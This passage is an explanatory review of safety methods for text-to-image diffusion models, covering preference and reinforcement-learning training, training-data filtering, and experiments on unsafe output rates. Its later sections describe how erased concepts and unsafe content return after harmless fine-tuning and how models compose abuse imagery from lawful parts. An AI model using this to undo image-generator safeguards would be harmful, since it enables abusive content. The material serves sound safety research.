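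| Unsafe share in base model | After ideal training, $\beta = 1$ | After ideal training, $\beta = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.7% | 0.01% |
| 20% | 8.4% | 0.17% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 87% |

In the bottom row, the prompt is for an unsafe picture and the base model nearly always produces one. Training strong enough to nearly eliminate unsafe pictures in the other rows has little effect here, because the base model produces so few safe pictures to reinforce. In the top row, which might describe a generator with heavily filtered training data, equally strong training lowers the share of unsafe pictures by at most two percentage points.

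The ideal optimum only reweights what the base model can already draw. A picture with zero probability under the base model keeps zero probability, however high its reward. An unsafe picture that the base model can draw keeps some probability, because $e^{r/\beta}$ is always positive, so this training can suppress content but cannot make it missing. Two safe pictures with the same reward also keep their relative odds. For example, if the base model put smoke in half of its bloodless battlefields, and smoke did not affect the reward, the ideally trained model would too.

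### Learning from pairs of pictures

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is designed to reach the same optimum without a separate reward model or new pictures generated during training. It trains on pairs of pictures for the same prompt, a preferred one $x^+$ and a rejected one $x^-$. DPO assumes that the chance of a judge preferring $x^+$ depends on the difference between the two rewards, $r(x^+) - r(x^-)$. The rearranged formula above expresses each reward in terms of the model's own probabilities, and $Z(c)$ cancels in the subtraction. Training can then adjust those probabilities to fit the recorded preferences.

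For diffusion models the exact probabilities are hard to compute, so Diffusion-DPO uses the error in predicting noise as a stand-in. If a network removes noise from a picture accurately, it gives pictures like that one a relatively high probability. Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, set out the loss, here with its constants and step weights gathered into $k$:

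$$\Delta = \big[\ell_\theta(x^+) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(x^+)\big] - \big[\ell_\theta(x^-) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(x^-)\big], \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log\, \text{sigmoid}(-k\Delta)$$

Here $\ell_\theta$ is the squared error of the network in training and $\ell_{\text{ref}}$ is that of the frozen original. Suppose the original has an error of 0.30 on both pictures. If training lowers the error on the bloodless painting to 0.28 and raises it on the one with wounds to 0.33, then $\Delta = -0.02 - 0.03 = -0.05$ and the loss falls. The loss also falls if the error rises on both pictures but rises more on the rejected one, so a falling loss does not guarantee that the preferred pictures are becoming more likely.

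Image pairs labelled with human preferences are expensive to collect. Xian, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* that human labels are also noisy and may stop being useful when the developer changes the base model. Their method instead compares two captions for a single image. Safety researchers have mostly avoided the cost of labelling by generating the pairs automatically.

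### How real training departs from the ideal

The formula treats every prompt separately, but a generator uses the same weights for all of them. Black and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion never succeeded at "a dolphin riding a bike". Training on that prompt alone would probably never have helped, because no attempt would have earned a useful reward. But the model improved on it after training on easier combinations of animals and activities. Safety training could work the same way. Training on milder prompts, for which the base model sometimes draws a safe picture, could carry over to the explicit prompts in the table's bottom row. This doesn't contradict the formula, because "never" in an experiment usually means very rarely.

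Training can also fall short of the optimum. If the unsafe share for a prompt is already 0.17%, fewer than 3 in 100 groups of 16 pictures contain an unsafe one. With a reward that measures only safety, the other groups provide no training signal, so progress slows when the unsafe share is low.

Reinforcement learning can also move a model too far from the original. DDPO limits the size of each update, but Black and colleagues chose not to study what happens when a model drifts too far. Without a penalty for drift, the best policy is to draw only the highest-scoring pictures. Kumar and colleagues include a penalty in SafeDiffusion-R1, their RL method, but they describe it as measuring the distance from the previous iteration of the model, so small steps can add up. Five ideal rounds with a penalty weight of $\beta = 1$, each measured from the last, produce the same result as one round at $\beta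 = 0.2$.

The reward is usually imperfect as well. If the classifier misses wounds in oil paintings, those paintings score 1, so training does not reduce how often the model produces them and may even favour them over safer ones.

### Preference training for safety

*AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), originally named SafetyDPO and still called that in other papers, uses preference pairs of closely matched pictures. A language model writes an unsafe prompt for each of 723 concepts in seven categories, then rewrites it with the unsafe element removed. The generator produces a picture from each version. Training favours the safe picture for the unsafe prompt, and a second loss term also favours it for the safe prompt, to preserve ordinary abilities. Because the safe picture comes from a different prompt, the model does not need to have produced it from the unsafe one, which avoids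 the problem in the table's bottom row.

Liu, Chen and colleagues used 15,690 pairs of prompts for training and 8,000 for testing. They trained a small set of added weights for each category, then merged the sets. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the share of unsafe pictures fell from 51% to 7% on their own test prompts and from 36% to 11% on I2P, a public benchmark of inappropriate prompts. Image quality on harmless captions hardly changed. FID (lower is better) rose from 69.77 to 70.96, and CLIPScore fell from 33.52 to 32.32. FID worsened more on the larger SDXL model, rising from 68.90 to 75.20 as unsafe output fell from 49% to 9%.

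They also tried training the generator to produce something closer to a refusal. When the preferred picture was plain black, 21% of outputs were still unsafe, and FID rose to 85.38. When it was the unsafe picture with a warning sign placed over it, 16% were unsafe, compared with 7% when it was a safe counterpart of the unsafe picture. Generators seem to learn a similar safe picture more easily than a blank one.

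Training against one category also suppressed all the others. Added weights trained only on hateful content reduced the share of unsafe pictures from 54% to 11% for sexual prompts and from 54% to 19% for violent ones. Weights trained only on self-harm cut the share for violent prompts to 26%. Liu, Chen and colleagues suggest that the categories share visual features, such as blood. A developer who trained only against self-harm could therefore also remove the wounds from the battlefield painting, and a quality test on everyday captions wouldn't reveal the loss.

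The method's effectiveness is less certain than these figures suggest. Lei and colleagues re-tested SafetyDPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found that it reduced unsafe pictures on I2P only from 38.0% to 32.6%. Their starting rate was close to the original study's 36%, so a stricter detector can't easily explain why so much more unsafe content remained. Kumar and colleagues, using a different detector, report an unsafe rate of 19.8% with SafetyDPO, against 48.9% for unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4. All three comparisons show a reduction, but its size varies widely.

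### Reinforcement learning for safety

Kumar and colleagues' SafeDiffusion-R1, from May 2026, trains Stable Diffusion 1.4 with GRPO. A common RL reward measures how well a picture matches its prompt, which creates an obvious problem: for an unsafe prompt, the unsafe picture matches best. They change the prompt's meaning inside the reward. HPSv2, a model related to CLIP, turns both texts and pictures into embeddings. Subtracting the average embedding of some unsafe descriptions from that of some safe ones gives a "safety direction", $v_{\text{safe}}$. If a prompt lies on the unsafe side, the program shifts its embedding $z_T$ before comparing it with the picture's embedding $z_I$:

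$$r = z_I \cdot \text{normalise}\big(z_T + \alpha\, v_{\text{safe}}\big), \qquad \alpha = 0.5$$

The generator therefore earns the most for a picture that matches a safer version of the request.

The training used about 1,900 prompts on nudity and 7,100 harmless ones on object counts, colours and positions. On I2P, the share of pictures that the Q16 classifier flagged fell from 48.9% to 18.1%. The training included no unsafe prompts about violence or hate, yet the flagged share fell from 46.3% to 17.3% for violence and from 44.2% to 16.0% for hate. The drop was smaller for harassment and illegal activity, to about 25% in both. These results are encouraging evidence of generalisation to unseen categories, but Q16, like the reward model, builds on CLIP, so the generator may partly have learned to avoid what CLIP-based models detect.

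The paper's abstract reports the 18.1% rate alongside a fall in nudity detections from 646 to 15, but no single model achieved both. The model with the 18.1% rate had 31 nudity detections. The model with 15 was trained with a reward built only from unsafe examples, and Q16 still flagged 33.4% of its pictures. Optimising harder against nudity seems to have weakened the broader effect.

GenEval accuracy improved from 42.1% to 47.8%, partly because the harmless training prompts resembled that test, though training on nudity prompts alone also raised it to 44.1%. But FID worsened from 37.35 to 52.28. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to training on the model's own synthetic pictures, but FID also worsens when pictures become less varied, which could also explain the result.

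In tests of other rewards, training only on unsafe prompts and penalising any match cut the average unsafe score from 0.99 to 0.018, but FID deteriorated from 90.91 to 167.49. A different reward without steering, combined with the 7,000 harmless prompts, kept FID at 99.59 but left the unsafe score at 0.246. Steering with the same prompts gave an unsafe score of 0.002 and an FID of 98.52. The harmless prompts were probably mainly responsible for preserving quality, and steering for the extra suppression.

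*Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Lee, 2026) freezes the generator and uses RL to train a small controller. At regular intervals during denoising, the controller estimates how unsafe the picture is becoming and decides how strongly to subtract the unsafe part of the prediction. Training rewards it for lowering the unsafe score and for producing an attractive picture that fits the prompt, and penalises it for intervening. Rewards during denoising, as well as at the end, help it learn which steps mattered. In a comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the unsafe rate was 19% with these rewards and 31% with only the final reward.

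In Han and Lee's main test, the controller reduced the rate from 41% to 21% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 44% to 23% on version 3.0. SAFREE, an earlier method that needs no training, reached the same 21% and 23%. The controller did better than SAFREE on prompts designed to defeat safeguards and degraded image quality less. Han and Lee trained and tested on the same seven categories, so they didn't test whether the controller generalises to unseen ones. Like other methods that steer sampling, the controller counts as blocking.

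| Method | Base model | Weights changed? | Unsafe on I2P prompts | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignGuard | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Yes | 36% → 11% | 69.77 → 70.96 |
| SafeDiffusion-R1 | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Yes | 48.9% → 18.1% | 37.35 → 52.28 |
| Han and Lee | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | No | 41% → 21% | 14.43 → 15.76 |

Detectors, prompts and FID settings differ between the rows, so the rows aren't comparable with one another.

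### The preference data set the boundary

The DPO loss contains only a preferred picture and a rejected one, and whoever labels the pair decides which is which, so the loss itself doesn't define "unsafe". Lei and colleagues gave the same pair opposite labels for different users. They had a language model infer the safety preferences of 1,000 simulated people from attributes such as age, religion and health, and built a dataset of 44,100 pairs. For an unsafe prompt, they labelled the safe picture as preferred if the concept was banned in the user's profile, and the unsafe picture if it was allowed. An added module feeds the profile into the generator, whose original weights stay frozen.

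The same trained model behaved very differently for different profiles. On SDXL, 58.0% of pictures were unsafe before training. After training, the figure was 39.0% for the most permissive of five test profiles and 9.6% for the strictest. The gap was much narrower on Stable Diffusion 1.5, at 25.6% against 20.3%, so the labels don't affect every model equally. The boundary was less reliable for concepts missing from the training data. According to a separate language-model judge, the trained model's unsafe rate was 12.4% on concepts it had seen and 35.2% on new ones, compared with 85.5% for the base model on the new concepts.

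The study shows that a generator learns to follow the labels it is trained on, whether or not they match a written policy. If OpenAI's policy allows wounds in a painting but the people labelling the image pairs always reject them, preference training would teach the generator the stricter rule. The study's users were simulated, so it can't show what real people want.

The permissive profile also produced better-looking pictures than unmodified SDXL, with a human-preference score of 0.302 against 0.284. Lei and colleagues attribute this to relaxing over-cautious constraints. But the unmodified model had none of their safety training to relax, so the preference training more likely changed how the pictures looked in general.

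### Restriction without a safety aim

Most reward training isn't about safety. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), a survey, lists several preference and RL methods that don't address it. Such methods can still restrict a generator. Suppose half of the base model's battlefield paintings show wounds and, for simplicity, that people rating pictures only on looks score each of those paintings 0.1 lower than the rest. In the ideal formula, only this gap divided by $\beta$ matters. With $\beta = 0.05$, the share showing wounds falls from 50% to 12%, and with $\beta = 0.02$ it falls to 0.7%. Nobody has labelled wounds as unsafe, and the raters may not have noticed their preference. The same arithmetic applies to a slightly less popular kind of face, brushwork or composition.

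Black and colleagues saw this kind of drift when they trained a model with DDPO. Rewarding aesthetic quality shifted its output from naturalistic pictures to artistic drawings. Rewarding a match to prompts about animals doing everyday activities made nearly all the pictures more cartoon-like, although nobody had requested that style. They suggest that the pretraining data may contain more cartoons than photographs of such scenes, or that LLaVA may recognise cartoons more easily. The effects of training also carried over to animals and objects that were not in the training prompts, so changes in style may spread beyond those prompts too.

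*Avoiding mode collapse in diffusion models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning* (2024) is devoted to this loss of variety, known as mode collapse. In the Flow-GRPO experiments, Liu, Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to maximise PickScore, a model of which pictures people prefer, with and without the divergence penalty. Without it, visual diversity collapsed, although image quality did not decline. Since the runs differed only in the penalty, its absence caused the collapse. With a suitable penalty, the model could reach the same high rewards without the loss of diversity, but training took longer.

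The quality measures did not reveal the collapse because they score one picture at a time, so a hundred nearly identical pictures of a battlefield can each get an excellent score. To detect the collapse, a developer has to compare many pictures made from the same prompt before and after training, and count what no longer appears.

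## Experiments that change the training data

Measuring the effect of training data takes far more computation than fine-tuning a copy of a finished model, because researchers must pretrain a separate model on each version of the data. SAGE's safety training took about 108 updates, while each model in a 2026 experiment on data filtering took 100,000.

### OpenAI's filters for DALL·E 2

OpenAI trained DALL·E 2 (2022) on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, after using classifiers to remove graphic violence and sexual content. For each category, staff wrote a specification and collected a few hundred pictures that matched it and a few hundred that didn't. OpenAI trained a classifier on these, then had people label more pictures chosen to correct its mistakes.

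To reduce false alarms, OpenAI had people label the pictures that the classifier flagged when its threshold was set to catch nearly everything unsafe. Most of these pictures were harmless. This method couldn't find the unsafe pictures that the classifier missed, so OpenAI also trained hundreds of versions of the classifier on different parts of the labelled data to see which unsafe pictures they tended to misclassify. It then searched the unlabelled collection for similar-looking pictures and had people label those too.

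OpenAI chose a strict threshold for the final filter, which removed about 5% of the dataset. Most of the removed pictures didn't violate OpenAI's policy. OpenAI accepted this because a developer can always fine-tune a model later to teach it something new, whereas removing something it has already learned is much harder.

To check the filter, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings, one on the full dataset and one on the filtered dataset. The filtered model generally produced less explicit or graphic content when asked for it. Since only the data differed, the filter caused the drop. OpenAI gave no rates, so the size of the drop is unknown.

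The comparison also showed that filtering increased the model's bias towards men. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, and the filtered model drew men almost exclusively. OpenAI suggested this happened because the original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, and because the classifiers themselves may have been biased. It counted words in the captions before and after filtering and found that the filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%.

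OpenAI corrected this by reweighting the pictures that remained. Its example is a dataset of half cats and half dogs, from which a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Two thirds of the remaining pictures show cats, but counting every dog picture twice restores the balance. For real data, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and used its answer as a weight:

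$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}$$

In the example, dogs make up 1/2 of the unfiltered data and 1/3 of the filtered data. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of pictures from each set, the chance that a dog picture is from the unfiltered set is $0.5/(0.5+0.333) = 0.6$, which gives the picture a weight of 1.5. A cat picture has a weight of 0.75, so dogs again count twice as much as cats. OpenAI kept this classifier simple on purpose, because a powerful one might have learned to reproduce the filter.

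The weights shrank the reductions of 14% and 6% to 1% and −1%. OpenAI also fine-tuned the filtered GLIDE model with these weights, and its pictures for the skewed prompts became much more like the unfiltered model's. The weights apply only to pictures that passed the filter, so they can't restore the violent or sexual ones it removed.

The same work included a change unrelated to safety, removing near-duplicate pictures from the training data. Earlier models had sometimes copied training pictures, mostly ones with many near-duplicates. The removal cut the dataset by almost a quarter. A model trained on the smaller dataset never reproduced a training picture in a test with 50,000 prompts, and human judges slightly preferred its pictures to those of a matched model trained on the full dataset.

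This skew is partly why OpenAI loosened the broad filters for DALL·E 3 in 2023. An early version could still produce sexual content, and the people DALL·E 3 drew by default tended to look white, young and female. Without a version trained under the old filters, it's impossible to say how much the looser ones contributed to either result.

### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2.0 on part of LAION-5B, a public dataset of captioned pictures from the web. A classifier gave each picture a score, called punsafe, for how likely it was to be explicit, and a filter removed pictures that scored above a threshold. The *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* calls the threshold of 0.1 conservative, since the filter could remove a picture even if the classifier rated it as probably harmless.

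The filter removed much more than pornography. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), it "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", and users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. Users also found it harder to imitate particular artists or depict celebrities. Fortune (2022) reports that Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, attributed only the loss of explicit content to the cleaned data, and the other changes to how the software encoded and received data. Version 2 had a new text encoder, so the filter did not cause every difference between it and version 1.

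*Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) compared Stable Diffusion 2.0 with version 1.4. On the sexual prompts in I2P, the share of inappropriate pictures fell from 35% to 29%, but across all of I2P's categories it was almost unchanged, at 39% and 40%. On a test of how often pictures of people from different countries come out nude, the rate fell from 36% to 12%. The drop on the sexual prompts is much smaller than those from safety fine-tuning, such as SAGE's fall from 34.3% to 1.2% on the same benchmark. But the two results come from different detectors, which also flag some unobjectionable pictures, so part of the remaining 29% may be false alarms.

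Stability AI released version 2.1 a few weeks later. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* describes the base version as 2.0 trained for 220,000 more steps at a threshold of 0.98, which removes only pictures that the classifier is almost certain are explicit. For the higher-resolution version, Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1* lists 55,000 more steps at 0.1 and then 155,000 at 0.98. Stability AI reported that the new filter still removed adult content but with fewer false alarms, and that 2.1 was better at anatomy, hands and many art styles.

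The difference between versions 2.0 and 2.1 comes from both a change in the data and post-training. Stability AI took the finished, released 2.0 model and trained it further on captioned pictures from the same source. The purpose was to show the model pictures that the first filter had removed, including some pictures of people.

The extra training was also fairly short, adding 220,000 steps, or about 16%, to the 1.4 million used for the base version of 2.0. Some of the improvement may have come simply from training for longer. To rule that out, Stability AI would have needed a third model, trained for the same number of extra steps with the threshold still at 0.1.

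Conversely, a developer could pretrain on a broad dataset and then continue training on a strictly filtered one. The generator might gradually stop drawing wounds even though no training example paired the word "wounds" with a bloodless picture and no reward penalised blood.

### How much a filter misses

Even an accurate filter misses many explicit pictures when the dataset is large. If 1% of a billion pictures are explicit, that makes 10 million. A filter that catches 95% of them leaves 500,000, and one that catches 99.9% leaves 10,000.

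If the same filter also wrongly flags 5% of the 990 million harmless pictures, it discards 49.5 million of them, more than five for every explicit picture it removes. With a stricter threshold, the filter would miss fewer explicit pictures but discard more harmless ones. This tradeoff is why OpenAI removed so many pictures its policy allowed.

Child-safety organisations recommend removing pictures of children from any dataset that also contains adult sexual content. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 automated ways of detecting children from the picture, the caption or both. The best caught 93.9% of the pictures of children, but it also flagged 35% of the pictures that showed only adults.

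They then filtered two datasets. In the smaller one, with 2.3 million pictures, an estimated 7% showed a child, but the filter removed 27% of the dataset, so roughly three quarters of what it removed showed no child. In the larger one, with 34 million pictures, the filter removed 87.3% of the pictures of children and left about 519,000. A slightly better detector existed for that dataset, but running it would have taken an estimated 11,920 days.

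A developer could instead train only on licensed or openly licensed pictures. Licensing depends on who owns a picture, not on what it shows, so a licensed collection could still contain violent or sexual material. It could also have gaps unrelated to safety. If it had many landscapes and portraits but few war paintings, a generator trained on it might draw wounds badly even though nobody had filtered out pictures of wounds. OpenAI trained DALL·E 3 on a mixture of licensed and publicly available pictures, so it isn't a clean example of this approach.

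### Varying the share of unsafe pictures

The share of the dataset made up by the half a million missed pictures may matter more than their number. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) tested this in *No Safe Dose* by training the same model on different mixtures of safe and unsafe pictures. Their lead author works at Black Forest Labs.

Friedrich and colleagues trained four flow-matching models, each with 1.2 billion parameters and a frozen text encoder. The data consisted of 7.94 million pictures made by other image generators. A classifier called LlavaGuard labelled 1.2% of them unsafe, in categories including violence, nudity, weapons and self-harm. The researchers trained one model on all the pictures, one with the unsafe pictures removed, and two with unsafe pictures repeated to increase their share. All four had the same architecture, settings and random seed. Each model made 10,000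 pictures, 1,000 from harmless prompts and 9,000 from prompts likely to produce something unsafe.

| Unsafe share of training data | Unsafe output, harmless prompts | Unsafe output, unsafe prompts | Unsafe output, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 18.3% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 0.9% | 22.8% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 28.2% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 0.5% | 29.2% | 26.4% |

More unsafe training data led to more unsafe output, but only with prompts that suggested unsafe content. Filtering did not measurably worsen FID or CLIPScore, although these metrics can miss damage, as they did for some fine-tuned models. Friedrich and colleagues trained five models on data with 0% unsafe images and five on data with 1.2%. The average rates of unsafe output were 17.7% and 21.8%, respectively, so the difference was not due to chance in a single training run.

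They also tested the share of unsafe pictures separately from their number. When they put the same 96,000 unsafe pictures into a dataset of 1 million instead of 7.94 million, the rate rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. With the unsafe share held at 0.6%, training a model for twice as long, so that it was shown each unsafe picture twice as often, raised the rate only from 18.4% to 18.8%.

They summarise the results with a curve, where $p$ is the percentage of unsafe pictures in the training data and $q$ the percentage in the output:

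$$q(p) = 16.6 + 10.6 \times \frac{p^{1.16}}{1.2^{1.16} + p^{1.16}}$$

The fraction is 0 when the data contain no unsafe pictures and approaches 1 as their share grows. At a share of 1.2%, it is exactly one half, so unsafe output has risen by half of the maximum increase. In the billion-picture example, filtering reduces the explicit share from 1% to about 0.05%. The fraction is then about 0.024, and the 500,000 pictures the filter missed add only about 0.3 percentage points to unsafe output.

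That is encouraging for filtering, but it goes beyond what the results show. Friedrich and colleagues did not test any share between 0% and 0.6%, and their largest dataset had fewer than 9 million pictures. An average over many kinds of content is also weak evidence about CSAM, where even one picture is a serious harm.

Filtering worked better for some categories than for others. Cutting unsafe pictures from 9.6% of the training data to 0% reduced nudity from 5.1% to 2.7% of all output, and violence from 7.1% to 5.0%. The model trained without any pictures labelled unsafe therefore still produced about 70% as many violent pictures. Weapons were the largest category of unsafe data, at 37.5%, but removing them reduced weapons in the output by only 0.8 percentage points. Hate and self-harm showed no consistent relationship with the amount of unsafe data. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that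 a model's output of nudity and wounds depends on the examples it has seen, while hate depends more on how a viewer interprets a scene. Based on these figures, a filter alone probably wouldn't keep wounds out of the battlefield painting.

### Composition

Even the model trained only on pictures that a classifier had judged safe produced unsafe output 16.6% of the time. The classifier might have missed some unsafe pictures, so Friedrich and colleagues removed every picture that any of four classifiers flagged, but the rate fell only to 13.6%. The training pictures might also have been unusual because other generators made them, but training on filtered photographs and other real web images instead raised the rate to 23.1%. The researchers conclude that the model was probably composing unsafe pictures out of safe ones.

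Composition means combining things that a model has learned separately. For example, a model can combine torn cloth, pale skin and red paint into something close to a wound. Generators would be of little use without this ability, but it also lets a model combine features that are lawful on their own into an illegal picture unlike anything in its training data.

Removing known abuse images from a dataset isn't enough to stop a model from generating CSAM if ordinary pictures of children and adult sexual content both remain, because the model can combine the two. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) calls this "compositional generalization", and *Position* (2026) lists preventing it as an open problem, partly because comprehensive filtering is difficult. The risk also helps explain why Stability AI filtered the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 so strictly. According to Fortune,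 Mostaque told users that the company had to choose between a model that could draw children and one that could draw pornography, because allowing both would be a disaster.

Filtering can prevent a model from combining concepts if it removes one of them completely from the training data. Creţu and colleagues cite a version of GLIDE trained on data with no people. Its developers couldn't get it to draw a person, but few customers would want a generator with that limitation.

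Creţu and colleagues tested the less drastic option of removing only pictures of children. For legal and ethical reasons, they used a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in. They trained pairs of models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, with the same starting weights, settings and order of pictures, and people judged the results. Filtering made the combination harder to produce, but the filtered models could still produce it with high probability in 12 attempts or fewer. The children in those pictures looked at least six years older than those in the unfiltered models' pictures.

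The filter also made the models worse at drawing permitted subjects, including playgrounds and, when asked for a "woman" or a "mother", young women. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filters for removing children from training data offer limited protection for closed models and none for open-weight ones. The experiment used glasses as a stand-in for abusive content, so it can't show how often a filtered model would produce actual abuse material.

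Even without the pictures that the filter missed, these models would have had some information about children, because only the denoising network learned from the filtered data. The text encoder had been trained earlier and stayed frozen, so it could still supply the network with the information that "child" and "toddler" have similar meanings. Filtering a generator's training pictures doesn't remove what its text encoder has learned elsewhere. Friedrich and colleagues' model also had a pretrained encoder.

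Some of the 16.6% may not be unsafe. A quarter of the way through training, when the pictures were presumably still crude, LlavaGuard flagged about 30% of the output even from models trained on no unsafe data. Friedrich and colleagues also had to shorten a later experiment because damaged pictures were triggering the classifier. Estimates of the filtered model's unsafe rate from four classifiers ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%. All four indicate that some unsafe output remains, but the true rate is uncertain.

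If composition is the main cause, filtering might become less effective as generators get better at combining ideas. Stability AI admits in its model card for version 2.0 that the model did poorly on "A red cube on top of a blue sphere". Friedrich and colleagues tested 17 open-weight models released between 2022 and early 2026 and found that the rate of unsafe output rose by about 6 percentage points a year. But tripling the size of their own model left its rate almost unchanged, at 16.3%, so size alone doesn't explain the trend.

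### Filtering compared with later training

A fair comparison between filtering and safety training needs four models: one with neither, one with each alone, and one with both. Friedrich and colleagues came close when they varied the text encoder. SafeCLIP is a version of the CLIP encoder that other researchers had fine-tuned to unlearn unsafe meanings. Training the generator with each encoder, on filtered and unfiltered data, gave these unsafe rates:

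| Text encoder | Unfiltered data (1.2% unsafe) | Filtered data (0% unsafe) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 18.5% | 14.7% |
| SafeCLIP | 13.0% | 9.6% |

Filtering alone lowered the rate by 3.8 points and the safer encoder alone by 5.5. Together they lowered it by 8.9 points, nearly the sum of the two. The encoder's safety training came first and the generator was trained with it from the start, so this experiment doesn't test post-training on the generator. The filter had only 1.2% of the data to remove, and it might have had a larger effect on a more heavily contaminated dataset.

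In the same study, Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their models for beauty rather than safety, using about 3,000 attractive pictures that four classifiers had all judged safe. Unsafe output rose in every model, from 16.6% to 25.3% in the one with no unsafe pretraining data and from 26.4% to 32.2% in the one with the most. After fine-tuning, the model trained on filtered data produced more unsafe pictures than the model trained on the original, unfiltered data had produced before fine-tuning (20.6%).

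They suggest that fine-tuning made the models more capable and realistic, and therefore better at drawing unsafe things. Overtraining is another possible explanation, since the models trained on each picture about 1,600 times. But when Friedrich and colleagues repeated the experiment on the filtered model with a twentieth of the steps, the rate rose by the same 8.7 points. Whatever the cause, a developer can't assume that a filter's benefit will last through later training, even if that training contains nothing unsafe. A developer also can't assume that training for attractive pictures will make a generator more restrictive, though it would if the raters disliked blood.

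Neither Friedrich and colleagues nor Creţu and colleagues compared data filtering directly with later safety training of the same generator. Friedrich and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning and left its interaction with data filtering for future work. Researchers could extend their experiment fairly simply by fine-tuning the models already trained on 0% to 9.6% unsafe data with pairs of unsafe prompts and safe pictures instead of attractive photographs. The result would show how much safety fine-tuning adds when the data are already clean, which matters because Black Forest Labs and other developers combine the two methods.

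## Whether suppressed content remains in the model

Suppose two generators both draw the battlefield painting without blood. The first learned to draw wounds in pretraining, and its developer later trained it to stop. The second had no wounds in its training data. Someone then trains both a little further on harmless pictures of landscapes and horses. If the first starts drawing wounds again, it can't have learned what they look like from those pictures, so it probably kept the ability from pretraining. The second has no such ability to recover and would need to be trained on images of wounds.

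If content returns with little or no new exposure, that is therefore evidence that later training suppressed it. This test doesn't require a copy of the model from before its safety training, which outsiders rarely have.

### Content that returns by accident

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) call this return "concept resurgence". They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 in four tasks: erasing 100 celebrities, the character Iron Man, three kinds of object (cars, ships and birds), and unsafe content (hate, harassment, violence and self-harm). They then fine-tuned each model for 1,000 steps on other material from the same domain. For the celebrity task, they used 250 pictures of ten other celebrities. For unsafe content, they used I2P prompts that had never produced a picture the Q16 classifier flagged.

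The table gives the share of test pictures that showed the erased content before and after this fine-tuning. ESD is Gandikota and colleagues' method.

| Method | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% → 69.3% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| SHS | 7.5% → 89.3% | 39.9% → 99.9% | 40.3% → 84.8% |
| SalUn | 36.3% → 93.9% | 83.1% → 91.3% | 84.0% → 87.2% |
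| SDD | 55.6% → 96.5% | 0.0% → 35.5% | Model stopped working |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

The celebrity results are the best evidence that the model kept its ability to depict erased subjects. Fine-tuning on pictures of ten people can't teach a model what someone else looks like, yet a face classifier recognised the celebrities erased with ESD in 95% of the pictures generated after fine-tuning. Iron Man reappeared in at most 37% of pictures.

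In a smaller test, with ten celebrities erased by MACE, some reappeared after only 20 training steps. Training also brought back unsafe content in Stable Diffusion 2.1, where unsafe output after ESD rose from 15.5% to 78.0%. In fewer than 1% of cases, an erased object appeared when the prompt asked for something else, such as a car in a picture of an airplane.

*SPQR* (2025) reports that many safety methods degrade substantially when a well-meaning user fine-tunes the model on harmless data. *The Illusion of Unlearning* (2025) reports that fine-tuning models on ten concepts in sequence revived concepts that had been erased from them, even when the new training used general or unrelated prompts.

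The results for unsafe content are harder to interpret than those for faces, because a generator can combine safe parts into something unsafe. Harmless fine-tuning can also raise unsafe output in a model that has little to recover. It did so by 8.7 points in Friedrich and colleagues' model, which was pretrained without pictures labelled unsafe. EraseDiff's rise from 31.7% to 87.6% is much larger, so recovered ability probably explains most of it, though the two studies used different prompts and detectors.

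Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned on generated pictures, at least for celebrities. If the original Stable Diffusion generated those pictures, training on them might have pulled the weights back towards the original model in general. Real photographs might have a weaker effect.

UCE was the most robust to fine-tuning. It changes the cross-attention weights in a single calculation so that, for example, a celebrity's name produces a generic person. Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect that this direct mapping explains the robustness. But UCE hardly suppressed unsafe content, leaving 64.9% of pictures unsafe before fine-tuning. MACE did better here, starting at 27.5% and staying near that level.

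### Redirecting the prompt or losing the ability

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways a method can stop a generator from drawing something. In "guidance-based avoidance", the method redirects the prompt, so that "wounds" now leads to a clean coat, though the network could still draw a wound if something else steered it there. "Destruction-based removal" damages the network's ability to draw wounds, which makes them unlikely whatever the prompt.

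One study compared seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ten kinds of object and three painters' styles. In one test, the original model began a picture of the erased concept and the edited model finished it. If the edited model had only lost the link between the concept's name and its appearance, it should often finish the picture correctly. If it had lost the ability to draw the concept, it should turn the picture into something else.

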